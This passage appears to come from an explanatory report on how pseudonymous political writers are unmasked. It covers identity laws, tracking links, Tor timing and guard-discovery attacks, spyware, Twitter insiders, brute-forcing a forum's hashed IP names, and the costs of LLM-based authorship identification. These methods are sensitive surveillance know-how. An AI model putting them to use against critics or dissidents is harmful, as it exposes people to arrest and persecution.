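| Russia's 2014 bloggers law | Blogger's name and contact details | The media regulator | The regulator, and in part the public |
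| Age checks | From a yes-or-no answer to a scan of an ID document | Usually a specialist contractor | The contractor, police with a legal demand, and thieves |

In 2012 China's national legislature ordered internet companies to identify their users, and the Cybersecurity Law repeated the duty from June 2017. A phone number is usually enough, because Chinese phone companies check identity documents before they sell a SIM card. Users can still post under nicknames if the platform knows who they are, so they can remain pseudonymous to one another but largely not to the state. Program Think avoided the rules by publishing on a foreign service, which is one reason the police needed another way to identify its author.

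In July 2025 China added a national online identity service, which is officially voluntary. A person registers once, with an identity document and a face scan, and receives a code that websites can accept in place of a name and ID number. This reduces the personal data each website holds, and so what a breach would expose. But it also gives the police ministry the information linking a person to all the accounts that use the code, so the ministry may no longer have to ask platforms for it. Critics fear that the state could use the code to shut someone out of all their accounts at once.

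China is one of more than 150 countries that require people to show identification to get a prepaid SIM card. Because many platforms ask for a phone number, this rule can link an account to a name even where no law requires platforms to identify their users.

From August 2014, Russia required bloggers with more than 3,000 daily readers to register with the media regulator, publish their surname and initials, and take on some of the legal duties of a news outlet. Parliament dropped the requirement in 2017, but in 2024 it passed a similar one for social media pages with more than 10,000 subscribers. Owners who don't register may not sell advertising, and other users may not repost their content. Thresholds like these take pseudonymity away only from writers with large audiences.

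### Age checks

Age checks, by contrast, are meant to keep children away from pornography and other harmful material. Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required sites that carry such material to use "highly effective" checks, such as an ID scan, an age estimate from a selfie, or confirmation from a bank or phone company. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages, and many other states have similar laws. Australia went further in December 2025 and barred under-16s from having accounts on major social media platforms, so the platforms have to estimate adults' ages too.

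None of these laws requires a site to know a visitor's name, so the effect on pseudonymous writers depends on how the site checks age. If a bank confirms only that a customer is over 18, the site has no identity to disclose later. If the site keeps a passport scan alongside a username, it already has a record linking the account to a real name. These checks can also apply to political writers, because discussion sites such as Reddit host adult material and politics under one account.

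In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that intruders might have seen the government ID photos of about 70,000 users after breaking into the systems of an outside company that handled its customer support. Most of these users had submitted the documents to appeal a decision that they were too young. The stolen support records also included usernames, email addresses and IP addresses. With the ID photos and these records, the intruders could link pseudonymous accounts to legal names without any court review. Discord's main age check was designed to keep much less data, but documents had accumulated in the appeals process, where a person needed to look at them.

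### Evidence that people fall silent

South Korea's identity-check rule is the best test of whether losing anonymity changes what people write. To curb abuse, the government required the largest websites from July 2007 to verify users' identities, mostly through their national registration numbers, before letting them comment. Users could still appear under a nickname. In 2009 the government extended the rule to all sites with more than 100,000 daily visitors. Google refused to apply it on the Korean version of YouTube and switched off uploads and comments there instead.

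The rule did little about abuse. By the communications regulator's own figures, malicious comments fell from 13.9% to 13.0% of all comments in the first year. Daegon Cho and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found a clearer drop in swearing across comments as a whole. Jisuk Woo of Seoul National University studied a political discussion board and found little change in slander but many fewer people taking part. If Woo is right, the rule deterred many people who had not been abusive.

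In 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of the Korean sites Nate and Cyworld, including registration numbers. In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the real-name rule. It found no clear evidence that illegal posts had decreased, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites, that people without a registration number struggled to comment, and that the stored data was itself a risk. It concluded that the public benefit was too small to justify the burden on free expression. A separate real-name rule for election periods lasted until 2021, when the Court struck it down too.

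Studies of surveillance suggest a similar effect, though less directly. Jonathon Penney (2016) counted views of Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "car bomb", before and after Edward Snowden's revelations about US surveillance in June 2013. Views had been rising, but they dropped immediately after the revelations and kept falling. The study concerns reading, and other events could have contributed, but people seem to have avoided a legal activity because they might be watched. In an experiment with 255 Americans, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of them of government monitoring, then asked whether they would discuss US air strikes online. The reminder made people who believed they held a minority opinion less willing to speak, mainly if they considered the monitoring justified. Stoycheff measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what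 they do.

The American cases are too few and too recent to show a trend. After DHS withdrew its demand, the Montgomery County accounts kept posting almost every day. Jon, who was never anonymous, told Natanson and Cox that the episode had made him less trusting and more paranoid, and that he wondered whether a delayed suitcase was connected to his email.

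## Losing anonymity through networks, devices, leaks and informers

A pursuer who can't get records from a platform, or would rather not ask, can try to get the IP address from the writer's device. Any web server receives the address of each device that requests a page, because it needs the address to send the page back. At least one government has apparently used this to find critics. Other governments have broken into phones or recruited platform staff. None of these methods involves reading the posts for style or clues.

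### Links that log an address

Between October 2012 and July 2013, Bahrain jailed 11 people for allegedly writing anonymous tweets that called the king things like "dictator". After an eight-month investigation by the activist group Bahrain Watch, its report *The IP Spy Files* (2013) concluded that the government had apparently identified its critics by sending them links. An account posing as an opposition figure or a friend would send the anonymous account a link to a page that recorded the IP address of anyone who clicked. The government could then make the Bahraini internet provider name the customer. This method didn't require help from Twitter, a foreign company that might have refused.

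The evidence that the government sent the links is good but circumstantial. In at least six cases, somebody had also opened the link from an address belonging to Bahrain's security forces, and an employee of the interior ministry's cybercrime unit seemed to run one of the fake accounts. In court, prosecutors would say only that they had obtained the defendants' addresses by "private methods that cannot be disclosed". In Silicon UK's *From Bahrain To Belarus*, the government said it was committed to protecting privacy.

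An address obtained this way can easily belong to the wrong person, because anyone can click on a link posted in public. Bahrain Watch documented a man who got a year in prison because someone had used his internet connection to open the link, though he had nothing to do with the account in question. The links could also lead to people losing their jobs. One company sacked a union leader after identifying him as the writer of anonymous tweets about its labour practices. Somebody had sent his account the same kind of link.

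Some of the accounts stayed active while their supposed owners were in prison. Defence lawyers used this to argue that the police had the wrong people, but Bahrain Watch thought the government was running the accounts to trap their followers. If so, each arrest gave the police a trusted account from which to send more links.

The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found a similar campaign aimed mostly at critics of the United Arab Emirates. Its report *Keep Calm and (Don’t) Enable Macros* (2016) counted 30 public tweets that sent such links to 27 targets. At least six of the targeted accounts seemed to belong to people whom the UAE had arrested, sought or convicted over their tweets, though this doesn't prove that the links led to the arrests. The linked page recorded what software the visitor's computer was running, then redirected the visitor to a harmless site. According to SecurityWeek,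 the page also tried to unmask visitors who used the anonymity network Tor, though with an outdated technique.

A flaw reported in January 2026 made it easier to expose the IP addresses of people using the messaging app Telegram. TechRadar's *Security researchers warn Telegram links can doxx you* describes a link that looks like an ordinary username but contains the settings for a proxy, a server that relays the user's traffic. When the user taps the link, the app tests the proxy by connecting to it directly, which exposes the user's IP address even if they already use a proxy to hide it. Telegram promised to add a warning to such links, according to Hackread's *Telegram to Add Warning for Proxy Links After IP Leak Concerns*.

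### Timing attacks on Tor

Tor makes a logged address much less useful. It sends traffic through three relays, mostly run by volunteers. The first relay has the user's address and the last has the address of the website they are visiting, but no single relay has both. A link like Bahrain's would record only the address of the last relay.

Someone who can watch both ends of a Tor connection may still be able to match them, because data leaves Tor moments after it enters, in a similar pattern. According to *RECTor* (2025), an attacker can do this by running many relays or by controlling the large networks and exchange points that Tor traffic crosses.

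Suppose somebody handles 2% of the traffic entering Tor and 10% of the traffic leaving it, and can identify users by matching the two. Tor keeps each user on the same first relay for months, so about 98% of users would be out of this person's reach for that whole time. The other 2% would have roughly one connection in ten exposed. Cimpanu (2026) reported in *Hacker hijacks 10% of Tor exit nodes* that a hacker hijacked more than 10% of Tor's exit relays in October 2026. To match traffic this way, the hacker would also need to see it entering Tor.

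Matching also gets harder as the number of connections grows. *InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a faster matching method that works well on about 200,000 connections, but its simulations suggest that real attackers would face many more candidates than earlier tests assumed, and that a much smaller share of them would have a match. This is the base-rate problem again. Comparing 200,000 entry connections with 200,000 exit connections means checking 40 billion pairs. A method that wrongly matched one pair in a million would produce 40,000 false matches, so if only 2,000 real pairs existed, fewer than 5% of its matches could be right.

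The best-known success was against the alleged operator of Boystown, a child abuse site. German police communicated with the suspect over Ricochet, a chat program that runs inside Tor. heise online's *Boystown investigations* explains that chat programs are unusually exposed because each message passes through the network immediately. The police could therefore choose when a burst of traffic would reach the suspect and look for the same burst at the relays they were watching. That led them to the suspect's first relay. They then reportedly had a phone company identify which of its customers was connecting to that relay.

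The Tor Project, which develops the software, calls this step a guard discovery attack because the first relay is known as the guard. The attacker makes the target's program repeatedly open connections until one passes through a middle relay that the attacker controls, which reveals the guard. The Tor Project's *Tor Vanguards Specification* describes an extra layer of protection against this. The user in the German case had a version of Ricochet that its developers had long since retired. In its post *Is Tor still safe to use?*, the Tor Project says it believes that police identified one person this way, while Schneier (2024), in *Law Enforcement Deanonymizes Tor Users*, gives the total as at least four.

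There is no public case of anyone using a timing attack to identify a political writer. A blogger who connects, publishes and logs off gives the attacker far fewer chances than someone whose chat program is online for hours. Heise also doubts that anyone could watch enough of Tor's roughly 8,000 relays to identify users in general this way.

Flaws in the browser may be a more practical danger. Antipov (2026) reports in *Луковая маршрутизация не спасла*, on a Russian security news site, that in November 2026 researchers got Tor Browser to reveal a user's real IP address without attacking the network.

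### Spyware

Tor does not protect a writer whose phone or computer has spyware on it, because the spyware can record what the writer types and capture the screen. It can also expose the writer's contacts and private conversations. To install it, a pursuer needs either a few minutes with the device or somewhere to send the attack, such as a phone number or email address.

Because the attack needs a target, most known victims are people whose names the government already had. In 2014 Bahrain Watch used leaked files to identify targets of spyware made by Gamma, a European company. They included lawyers and an opposition leader, Common Dreams (2014) reported. The leaked messages also suggest that infections were hard to maintain. One customer complained that infected targets stayed online for only a few days before needing to be infected again.

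Pseudonymous writers can be exposed through the phones of people they trust. In 2018 Citizen Lab concluded with high confidence that Pegasus, spyware sold by the Israeli company NSO Group, had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a well-known Saudi critic living in Canada. He had tapped on a fake parcel notification. According to CNN, Abdulaziz and the journalist Jamal Khashoggi had been planning to send foreign SIM cards to people in Saudi Arabia so they could run Twitter accounts the government couldn't trace. Anyone reading the phone could have learned about the plan and perhaps about the people it was meant to protect. Nobody has shown publicly that any of them came to harm as a result.

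More recent attacks don't require the victim to tap anything. In January 2025 WhatsApp notified about 90 people, including journalists and activists, that somebody had targeted them with Graphite, spyware made by the Israeli company Paragon. Citizen Lab later found traces of it on the phones of two European journalists.

In Serbia the authorities used the simpler method of taking the phone. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) describes police using a commercial tool to unlock activists' and journalists' phones during detentions or interviews, and spyware called NoviSpy appearing on some of them afterwards. One journalist had left his phone at reception when he went to a police station after a traffic stop. Police may search a writer's phone even if the writer isn't a suspect, just to see who else is in a group chat.

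### The Saudi agents inside Twitter

An employee with access to user records can look up an account without any legal demand and without alerting its owner, so a pursuer only needs to find someone willing to do it. Ahmad Abouammo, who handled Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East, could use an internal tool called Profile Viewer to see the email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses behind accounts.

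According to the court record in the US Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), Abouammo met Bader Binasaker in London in December 2014. Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman (now the Saudi crown prince), gave him a watch that Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. About a week later, Abouammo began looking up the account's private details. Binasaker wired him $100,000 in February 2015 and the same amount twice more over the following year. Abouammo also introduced Binasaker to Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer with wider access, who looked up @mujtahidd repeatedly between May and September 2015. Twitter questioned Alzabarah in December, and he fled to Saudi Arabia the next day.

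A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and of fraud, money laundering and falsifying a document. It acquitted him on five other fraud counts. He was sentenced to three and a half years in prison. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors had brought the document charge in the wrong state. The ruling didn't affect the other convictions, and Abouammo had left prison a year earlier, the Miami Herald reported.

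The trial judge wrote that there was "no direct evidence" that Abouammo had passed the details on, but a lot of circumstantial evidence. His WhatsApp messages with Binasaker, which could have included the details, were never recovered. The trial established that Saudi Arabia had an agent inside Twitter who opened critics' records, but not that the records led to any particular arrest. The evidence is weaker for two Saudi men who are often described as victims of the scheme.

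| Account | Evidence that Twitter insiders exposed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| @mujtahidd | Logs show that both employees opened its private details many times | Still posting in 2017 |
| @HSANATT | Logs show that Abouammo looked up its email address | Twitter had suspended it for impersonating a Saudi official |
| @sama7ti | A lawsuit alleges that insiders passed on the owner's details | Abdulrahman al-Sadhan arrested in March 2018 and sentenced to 20 years |
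| Kashkool | An unsubstantiated newspaper report | Turki al-Jasser arrested in March 2018 and executed in June 2025 |

Al-Sadhan was an aid worker who mocked the Saudi leadership on the Twitter account @sama7ti. Secret police took him from his office at the Red Crescent, and prosecutors used 200 printed tweets as evidence. His family alleged in a lawsuit that two Twitter employees exposed him in 2015 and opened more than 6,000 profiles between them. In *Al-Sadhan v. Twitter Inc* (2024), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case against the company because one claim came too late and the other didn't meet the legal standard. The judge didn't have to decide whether the employees had exposed him. Al-Sadhan was arrested three years after the alleged leak and could have been identified some other way, though his family says Saudi agents often watch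 people for years before acting. As of March 2026 he was still in custody and out of contact with his family, according to PEN America's *Abdulrahman Al-Sadhan*.

Al-Jasser, a journalist, was arrested three days after al-Sadhan. Human Rights Watch (2025) states as fact that he ran Kashkool, an anonymous account that reported on royal corruption and closed soon after his arrest. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Saudi Arabia executes journalist Turki al-Jasser on treason, terrorism charges* (2025) says only that the authorities believed he ran it, and MENA Rights Group's *Saudi journalist executed after 7 years in prison* says only that they suspected he did. His trial was secret, so nobody outside the Saudi state can check whether he ran the account. In November 2018 the British newspaper Metro quoted a source who said that Twitter's Dubai office had revealed his identity, but the same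 report wrongly said he had died under torture. He contacted his family in January 2020.

In 2023 a Saudi court sentenced Muhammad al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death for tweets, retweets and YouTube activity, even though his two Twitter accounts reportedly had only ten followers between them. His sentence has since been reduced to 30 years in prison. It isn't publicly known how the police found the accounts, but they may have looked for them because his brother, who lives in Britain, is a prominent critic of the Saudi government.

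### Leaked records and usernames that gave away addresses

Once records leak, anyone can search them. In September 2021 hackers published the files of Epik, an American company that registered web addresses for many far-right sites. The files included the details of customers who had paid extra to keep their names out of public registers. Journalists and researchers used the files to work out who was behind particular sites. The unnamed social media user who tried to explain how police had found Program Think's author also relied on leaked databases.

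A site can also expose its users without anyone breaking into it. Economics Job Market Rumors is a forum where economists gossip, anonymously and often abusively, about jobs and each other. The forum gave each poster a four-character name calculated from their IP address and the discussion, so the name stayed the same within a discussion but changed in the next. The calculation used a hash function, a formula that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The forum called the result one-way encryption, and its administrator once offered a million dollars to anyone who could guess his IP address.

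*Anonymity and Identity Online* (Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen, 2024) showed that a computer can find which IP addresses could have produced a given name without running the formula backwards. It can try every address, because there are only about 4.3 billion of the common type. Four characters allow only 65,536 different names, so about 65,536 addresses fit any one post. But if the same person posts in a second discussion and gets a second name, only about one wrong address will fit both by chance.

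The researchers didn't know which posts came from the same person, so they looked for addresses that fitted many more posts within a short period than would be expected by chance. This required almost nine quadrillion hashes, which modern graphics processors can calculate. The method recovered 47,630 addresses, including the administrator's, and assigned 66.1% of about seven million posts to them, or roughly 100 posts per address. It missed most people who posted only once or twice, but the researchers think it found nearly every address in regular use.

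Ederer and colleagues stress that an IP address is not the same as a person, and they published only the administrator's address. However, about 15% of the posts came from university networks, and a university can often tell who was using its network at a given time. The researchers acknowledge that linking posts by address could also identify some individuals.

The forum changed its formula the day after a summary of the research appeared in May 2023, and again after the first presentation in July. The changes did not protect people who had already posted, because anyone with a copy of the old pages could repeat the analysis.

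Sites sometimes reveal facts about their users on purpose. In November 2025 X began showing the country where each account is based, partly to expose foreign propaganda. It listed other countries, including Nigeria, for several popular accounts that posted as American supporters of Donald Trump, though it admitted that some locations might be wrong. Learning that someone is in Nigeria provides only about five bits of information, but it would help a pursuer who had been searching the wrong continent.

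### Allies, slips and crowds

Some pseudonymous writers are exposed by former allies. In 2016 an account called Ricky Vaughn was among the most influential pro-Trump voices on Twitter. In April 2018 Paul Nehlen, a far-right politician who had fallen out with the account's owner, named him as Douglass Mackey, relying on a secret that somebody had shared rather than on technology. HuffPost confirmed the identification. Prosecutors later charged Mackey over posts in which he told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in July 2025.

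The case of NightJack, an English police officer's blog that won the Orwell Prize for political writing in 2009, shows how hard it can be to tell which method a pursuer used. The Times wanted to name the author, and a judge refused to stop it after hearing that a reporter had worked out the name from public information. The reporter had first got into the author's email account, then looked for public facts that pointed to the same name. The Times paid the author £42,500 in damages in 2012. Police could hide their use of an illegal phone search or an informer in the same way. An AI system that finds plausible public evidence for a name they already have would make this easier.

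Many writers give themselves away by reusing a username. *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?* (Perito, Castelluccia and colleagues, 2011) found that usernames alone could link a significant portion of people's profiles across sites. Unusual names are easier to link. *Web Tracking*, a 2015 survey of the field, reports that a model trained on over ten million usernames estimated their average information content at above 35 bits, slightly more than it takes to single out one person in the world. More than 70% of the usernames contained part of the owner's real name. If a political blogger writes under a rare name they once used on a gaming forum, the link between the two accounts may have been public for years.

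Photographs can do the same, as they did with the blog *A Gay Girl in Damascus*. It was supposedly written by Amina Arraf, a Syrian-American lesbian, and covered the 2011 uprising. When a post in June said that armed men had seized her, supporters began looking for her and found that her portraits showed a woman in London who had nothing to do with the blog. Readers and journalists then compared other pictures with an online album belonging to the wife of Tom MacMaster, an American studying in Edinburgh, and checked old addresses and internet records. He confessed within a week. The exposure served the public, since activists had spent days trying to rescue someone who didn't exist, but strangers also examined the London woman's face and life because somebody had copied her pictures.

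A crowd can look for thousands of people at once. After the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, a website collected tips giving the names and employers of people who had posted approvingly or harshly about his death. Its operators said they had received tens of thousands of tips. Reuters counted more than 600 Americans whom employers had fired, suspended or otherwise disciplined over such comments. Many had posted under their own names, so the crowd often only had to find their employer. The crowd also made mistakes. A Wisconsin school district received a flood of angry messages about a staff member who hadn't written the post in question.

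### Matching friends, links and hours

Statistical methods can identify people from patterns in their online activity, such as which accounts they follow, without using anything they wrote. In 2009 Narayanan and Shmatikov, who had carried out the Netflix attack, tested whether they could match a network of friendships with all the names removed to a public one. They began with a few people they could already place in both networks. If an unnamed account was connected to several of those people, they looked for someone in the public network with similar connections, and each new match helped them find the next. Among people with accounts on both Twitter and the photo site Flickr, the method identified 30.8% correctly and 12.1% wrongly.

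A pursuer could identify a pseudonymous writer from the accounts they follow, even if their posts reveal nothing. For example, the writer might open a new account and then follow the same friends, local journalists and football club as on their old one.

Browsing histories can also identify people, as Jessica Su, Ansh Shukla and colleagues showed in *De-anonymizing Web Browsing Data with Social Networks* (2017). People tend to click on links in their social media feeds, and those links differ from person to person because everyone follows a different set of accounts. Given a browsing history without a name, the researchers calculated which Twitter user's feed would best explain the links in it. In simulations, 30 links from Twitter were enough to pick the right user more than half of the time. When nearly 400 volunteers donated their real histories, the method identified over 70% of them.

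The danger for a political writer is instead that an internet provider or employer, which already knows whose browsing history it holds, could use the method to find the pseudonymous Twitter account the writer uses to read the news. This works only if the account publicly follows others and the history shows which pages the writer opened. Encryption now often hides those pages from a provider, but not from software on a work computer. Advertising companies hold such histories too.

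The times at which someone is active can also link their accounts. *Batching of Tasks by Users of Pseudonymous Forums* (2022) points out that people often do similar jobs in one sitting. A scientist who reviews two papers on the same evening may post both reviews within minutes of each other. An author of one paper who knows who reviewed the other can then guess who reviewed their own. Someone who edits Wikipedia from two accounts, one after the other, can be linked to both in the same way. Writers who take donations in Bitcoin have a related problem, since one payment often draws on several of the owner's addresses, which suggests to anyone reading the public ledger that the same person controls them all.

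## What automated identification adds to the power of states, companies and private pursuers

Governments had used most of the methods described in the last two sections against critics before language models could identify people from their posts. The new method may add little for a pursuer who already has good records, but it may help a lot if the pursuer previously had no way to find out who wrote the posts.

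People worried about this long before the models could do it. Grech (2016), in *Those Prying Eyes*, a profile of Arvind Narayanan for Princeton's alumni magazine, warned that governments and companies might be able to trace anonymous bloggers by their style. Narayanan told Grech that the move online had given people more privacy from those around them, but that companies or the government might now be watching instead. The argument that AI strengthens the powerful goes roughly like this:

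1. Identifying the author of a pseudonymous account is becoming cheap.
2. Governments and large organisations hold the named data and the computing power to do it to many people at once.
3. Individuals can't do the same to governments and large organisations.
4. So power shifts from individuals to governments and large organisations.

Automated identification gives some governments more power, mainly over critics they could not reach before, but much smaller pursuers may gain proportionally more.

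### The price of a million accounts

Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile for their web-searching agent. At that price, trying to identify the people behind a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million, which a state can afford but almost no citizen can. Spyware costs far more per target. The New York Times reported in 2016 that NSO Group, which sells Pegasus, charged $500,000 for installation and another $650,000 to infect ten iPhones, so $4 million would have bought access to about 54.

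A broad search costs much more per critic found than per account searched, because most of the accounts have no findable author. The table uses the same invented rates as the earlier example of a million accounts. Both assume that the method correctly names half of the people in the pool, gives the wrong name for another 2%, and wrongly names somebody for 1% of the accounts whose author isn't in the pool.

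| Accounts whose author is in the pool | Right names | Cost per right name | Names to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | $2 to $8 | 520,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | $200 to $800 | 15,100 |
| 100 | 50 | $20,000 to $80,000 | 10,051 |

Checking the names also takes work. If an officer needs a day for each one, the 10,051 names in the last row would take one person about 40 years, or 300 people about seven weeks. Some police forces have that many people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement whose reports claimed that 300 operators in one province worked on covert influence operations. A state's main advantage in a broad search may be its staff, who can also question people and search homes.

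A sensible pursuer with a million accounts to search would first use a cheap model to discard those that never mention politics. Running the agent on the remaining 10,000 would cost a hundredth as much as running it on all of them. Having a model recognise writers from memory is cheaper still. Each attempt in the study by Desai and colleagues cost about three cents, so a million texts would cost around $30,000, but the model would recognise only writers with a lot of text in its training data.

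Trying to identify a single account costs a few dollars, whether the searcher is a jealous colleague or a government ministry. Low prices therefore favour large organisations mainly when they search many accounts, which is also when most of the method's errors occur.

### Who has the data

Some governments hold data linked to real names that nobody else has. China requires platforms to know who their users are, so it could in principle draw on a huge archive of everyday writing by people it can already identify. A ministry could compare an anonymous account on X with the posts of identified users on Weibo, a Chinese platform.

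Lermen and colleagues extrapolated from their LinkedIn test to a pool of 100 million candidates and estimated that the method would still find 27% of the people sought, at 90% precision. This is a very rough guess, since the pool is over a thousand times larger than any they tested. It also assumes that every candidate has written as much about themselves as an active Hacker News user. Even a result a tenth as good would matter to a state. Nobody has shown that any government has tried such a search.

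In Mali, a single consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from the country's mobile operators, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Claude did work that would normally need a team of engineers. A citizen with the same model couldn't have got the data, because it came from companies that a government can order to cooperate.

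Much other named data is public, or for sale to people who hold no official position. The agent that named 67% of the Hacker News users in its test relied on ordinary web pages. China Justice Observer (2026) reported that in May 2026 China's Supreme People's Court publicised the case of Lin and Wang, who had collected hundreds of millions of personal records between 2023 and 2025 to build a commercial search service. Chinese internet users call exposing somebody with such data "box-opening".

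The lasting advantage of large organisations is private data that ties names to writing or to accounts, such as identity registers, message archives and staff email. Computing power matters less, because anyone can rent access to a strong model by the request, and many people can run an open-weight model on their own equipment.

### Text analysis beside the other routes

The table compares text analysis with the main alternatives. The entries describe typical cases, and many of them vary by country.

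| | Text analysis | Legal demand or identity register | Tracking link | Spyware | Insider or informer | Leaked records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the pursuer must control | Public posts and a model | Authority over whoever holds the records | A page the target will open, and a source for the name behind the address | An attack tool and the target's number or email | Someone who knows, or can look it up | A copy of the data |
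| Cost per person | Cents to $4, plus checking | An official's time, sometimes minutes | Low, but takes patience | About $115,000 at NSO's 2016 price for ten phones | From nothing to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Little or nothing |
| Reach across borders | Anywhere | Weak against foreign companies | Finds the address anywhere, the name mostly at home | Anywhere | Wherever the person has access | Anywhere |
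| Use on old posts | Yes, for as long as a copy exists | Until the company deletes its logs | No | Only through what is on the device | Yes, if records or memories survive | If the leak covers the account |
| Errors | Many in broad searches, fewer in small pools | Few, mostly the wrong person in a household | Anyone who clicks can get the blame | Few | Few from records, more from gossip | Some, from old or shared details |
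| Does the target find out? | Almost never | Sometimes, if the company gives notice | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Only that a leak happened |
| Legal remedy | Little, apart from data protection law in some places | Challenge in court, where courts are independent | Weak against a state | Lawsuits and hacking laws, slow and uncertain | Prosecution of the insider | Claims against the company that lost the data |

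Text analysis is the only one of the six that needs nothing except what the writer has published. A writer can stop clicking on links, and a company can delete its logs, but posts from 2012 stay available to any model released later. The target also gets no warning and so has no chance to object. Most of the American demands on EFF's list were withdrawn, usually after a user or a company objected.

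The main weakness of text analysis is that it makes errors, which other methods of identification could correct. Police might use it to find three suspects, for example, and then check the phone records of all three. The method is therefore most useful to a pursuer who can confirm a guess but would otherwise not know where to look.

### Governments at home and abroad

A government with strict identity rules already has the phone number or ID behind most accounts on its domestic platforms. Text analysis adds little there because police can look users up instead of guessing who they are. It may still help link a banned user's new account to the old one, or identify someone who used a borrowed SIM card.

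Domestic censors gain more from AI that reads posts quickly than from AI that identifies authors, because their harder problem is finding the critical posts among millions of harmless ones.

States may find it harder to identify exiles and people who post on foreign platforms. X, Google and Reddit may refuse a demand from Beijing or Riyadh, and Saudi Arabia had to recruit employees inside Twitter to get user records. Text analysis may give states a way to identify these people that they would otherwise lack, because it works from anywhere on public posts and needs no cooperation from the platform. They may also have useful material about emigrants, such as travel records and what the emigrants wrote on domestic platforms before they left.

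Once a government has a name, it can put pressure on people still within its reach. The reports OpenAI saw described tactics against the families of dissidents abroad. In one case, operators claimed to have posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law.

The method may work less well than this suggests, because people change how they write when they move between platforms, and many exiles start writing in a new language. The older methods lost more than half their accuracy between blogs and Twitter feeds, and nobody has published a test on exiles. Still, the state could start with a small pool of candidates, since only a few thousand people may have left a given city for a given country.

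An American agency can usually get account records with a subpoena, but it risks a court challenge and bad publicity when it seeks a critic's name. With text analysis, it would not have to go through the platform or a judge, and the user would not be notified. The First Amendment would still forbid the agency to punish lawful speech, but the critic would have to discover how the agency had identified them.

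### What is known about the search for Program Think

The blogger Program Think is a good test case, having lived in China, published on foreign services and avoided identification for 12 years. The Chinese government had little power over those services. When it asked GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove the blogger's map of leaders' family connections, GitHub left the project online. That was Beijing's first takedown request to GitHub, according to The New York Times' *China Took Her Husband. She Was Left to Uncover His Secret Cause* (2023).

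Even the link between Ruan Xiaohuan and the blog is an inference, which The New York Times called "virtually impossible to confirm". A date in the judgment also fits. It dates the illegal articles from June 2009, as Gan reported for CNN, the month Program Think announced that it was time to write about something other than technology. The five-page judgment became public only after his wife, Bei Zhenying, disclosed it to a lawyer, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Chinese blogger Ruan Xiaohuan sentenced to 7 years in prison* (2023). It doesn't explain how the police found him.

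Some details, including the trouble with the home internet, suggest that the police had a suspect well before the arrest in May 2021. Bei also told The New York Times that Ruan once mentioned a police officer approaching him in a Burger King where he was a regular and asking whether he came there often. If ChinaAid's sources are right that the police were watching him from early 2021, the officers who kept his laptop running on the way to the station may have been collecting proof against someone they already suspected, though these details don't explain why they suspected him.

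The blog's text would have been a poor place to start. The New York Times noted that it contained almost no identifying details. Followers knew that the author was a programmer in mainland China with about ten years in information security. If 100,000 people fitted that description (an invented number), a pursuer would have needed nearly 17 more bits of information to single one out. Ruan also left little signed writing for a program to compare with the blog, since he refused to use social media and had left his last job in 2012. A magazine interview was one of the few public samples of his voice.

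Bei had only Ruan in mind when she found the blog by searching for "2021, missing, blog". She recognised his voice in it, which helped convince her that he was the author. A program could have made much the same comparison for police who already suspected Ruan, and it would have left no public trace.

The best available explanation of how the police identified Ruan is still a link that a social media user found in leaked databases between the blog's Gmail address and one of Ruan's old work email addresses. The user had published it about a year before VICE's report, hoping to prevent a secret trial, but it was overlooked among other theories. If the police used the same link, one old email address exposed Ruan despite 12 years of careful writing, and the state needed no special power to find it.

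### What state-linked users ask AI to do

The clearest evidence about how governments use AI against critics comes from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic look for misuse of their models, ban the accounts responsible and publish some of the cases. These involve finding relevant posts, gathering information about known people, or identifying unknown ones. The first two uses are common in the reports.

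OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes users, probably in China, who drafted sales pitches for a tool that read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram, Reddit and other foreign platforms. According to the pitches, the tool looked for calls to attend human rights protests and passed them on to Chinese authorities. The users also claimed to have sent information to embassies and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI couldn't check those claims.

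OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user who wanted help with a similar project, a social media "probe" that would search six platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Another user wanted help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records, to give officials early warning of journeys by Uyghurs they considered high-risk. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring.

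Two requests in the same report came close to deanonymisation. One user asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which included neither the funding sources nor the organisers' names. These were ordinary questions to a chatbot, and a purpose-built agent might have done better. OpenAI thought that the users in these cases were individuals and that no institution had adopted its service.

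The law enforcement user in OpenAI's 2026 report described much bigger operations, with over 100 tactics meant to "identify, pressure, disrupt, and silence" critics. Teams had reportedly published personal information about more than 20 dissidents on a website, and they also worked offline. The user's reports mention the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, but OpenAI's report doesn't explain how officers connected the tweet with her. The user described AI as a tool for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, and OpenAI's report doesn't mention authorship analysis.

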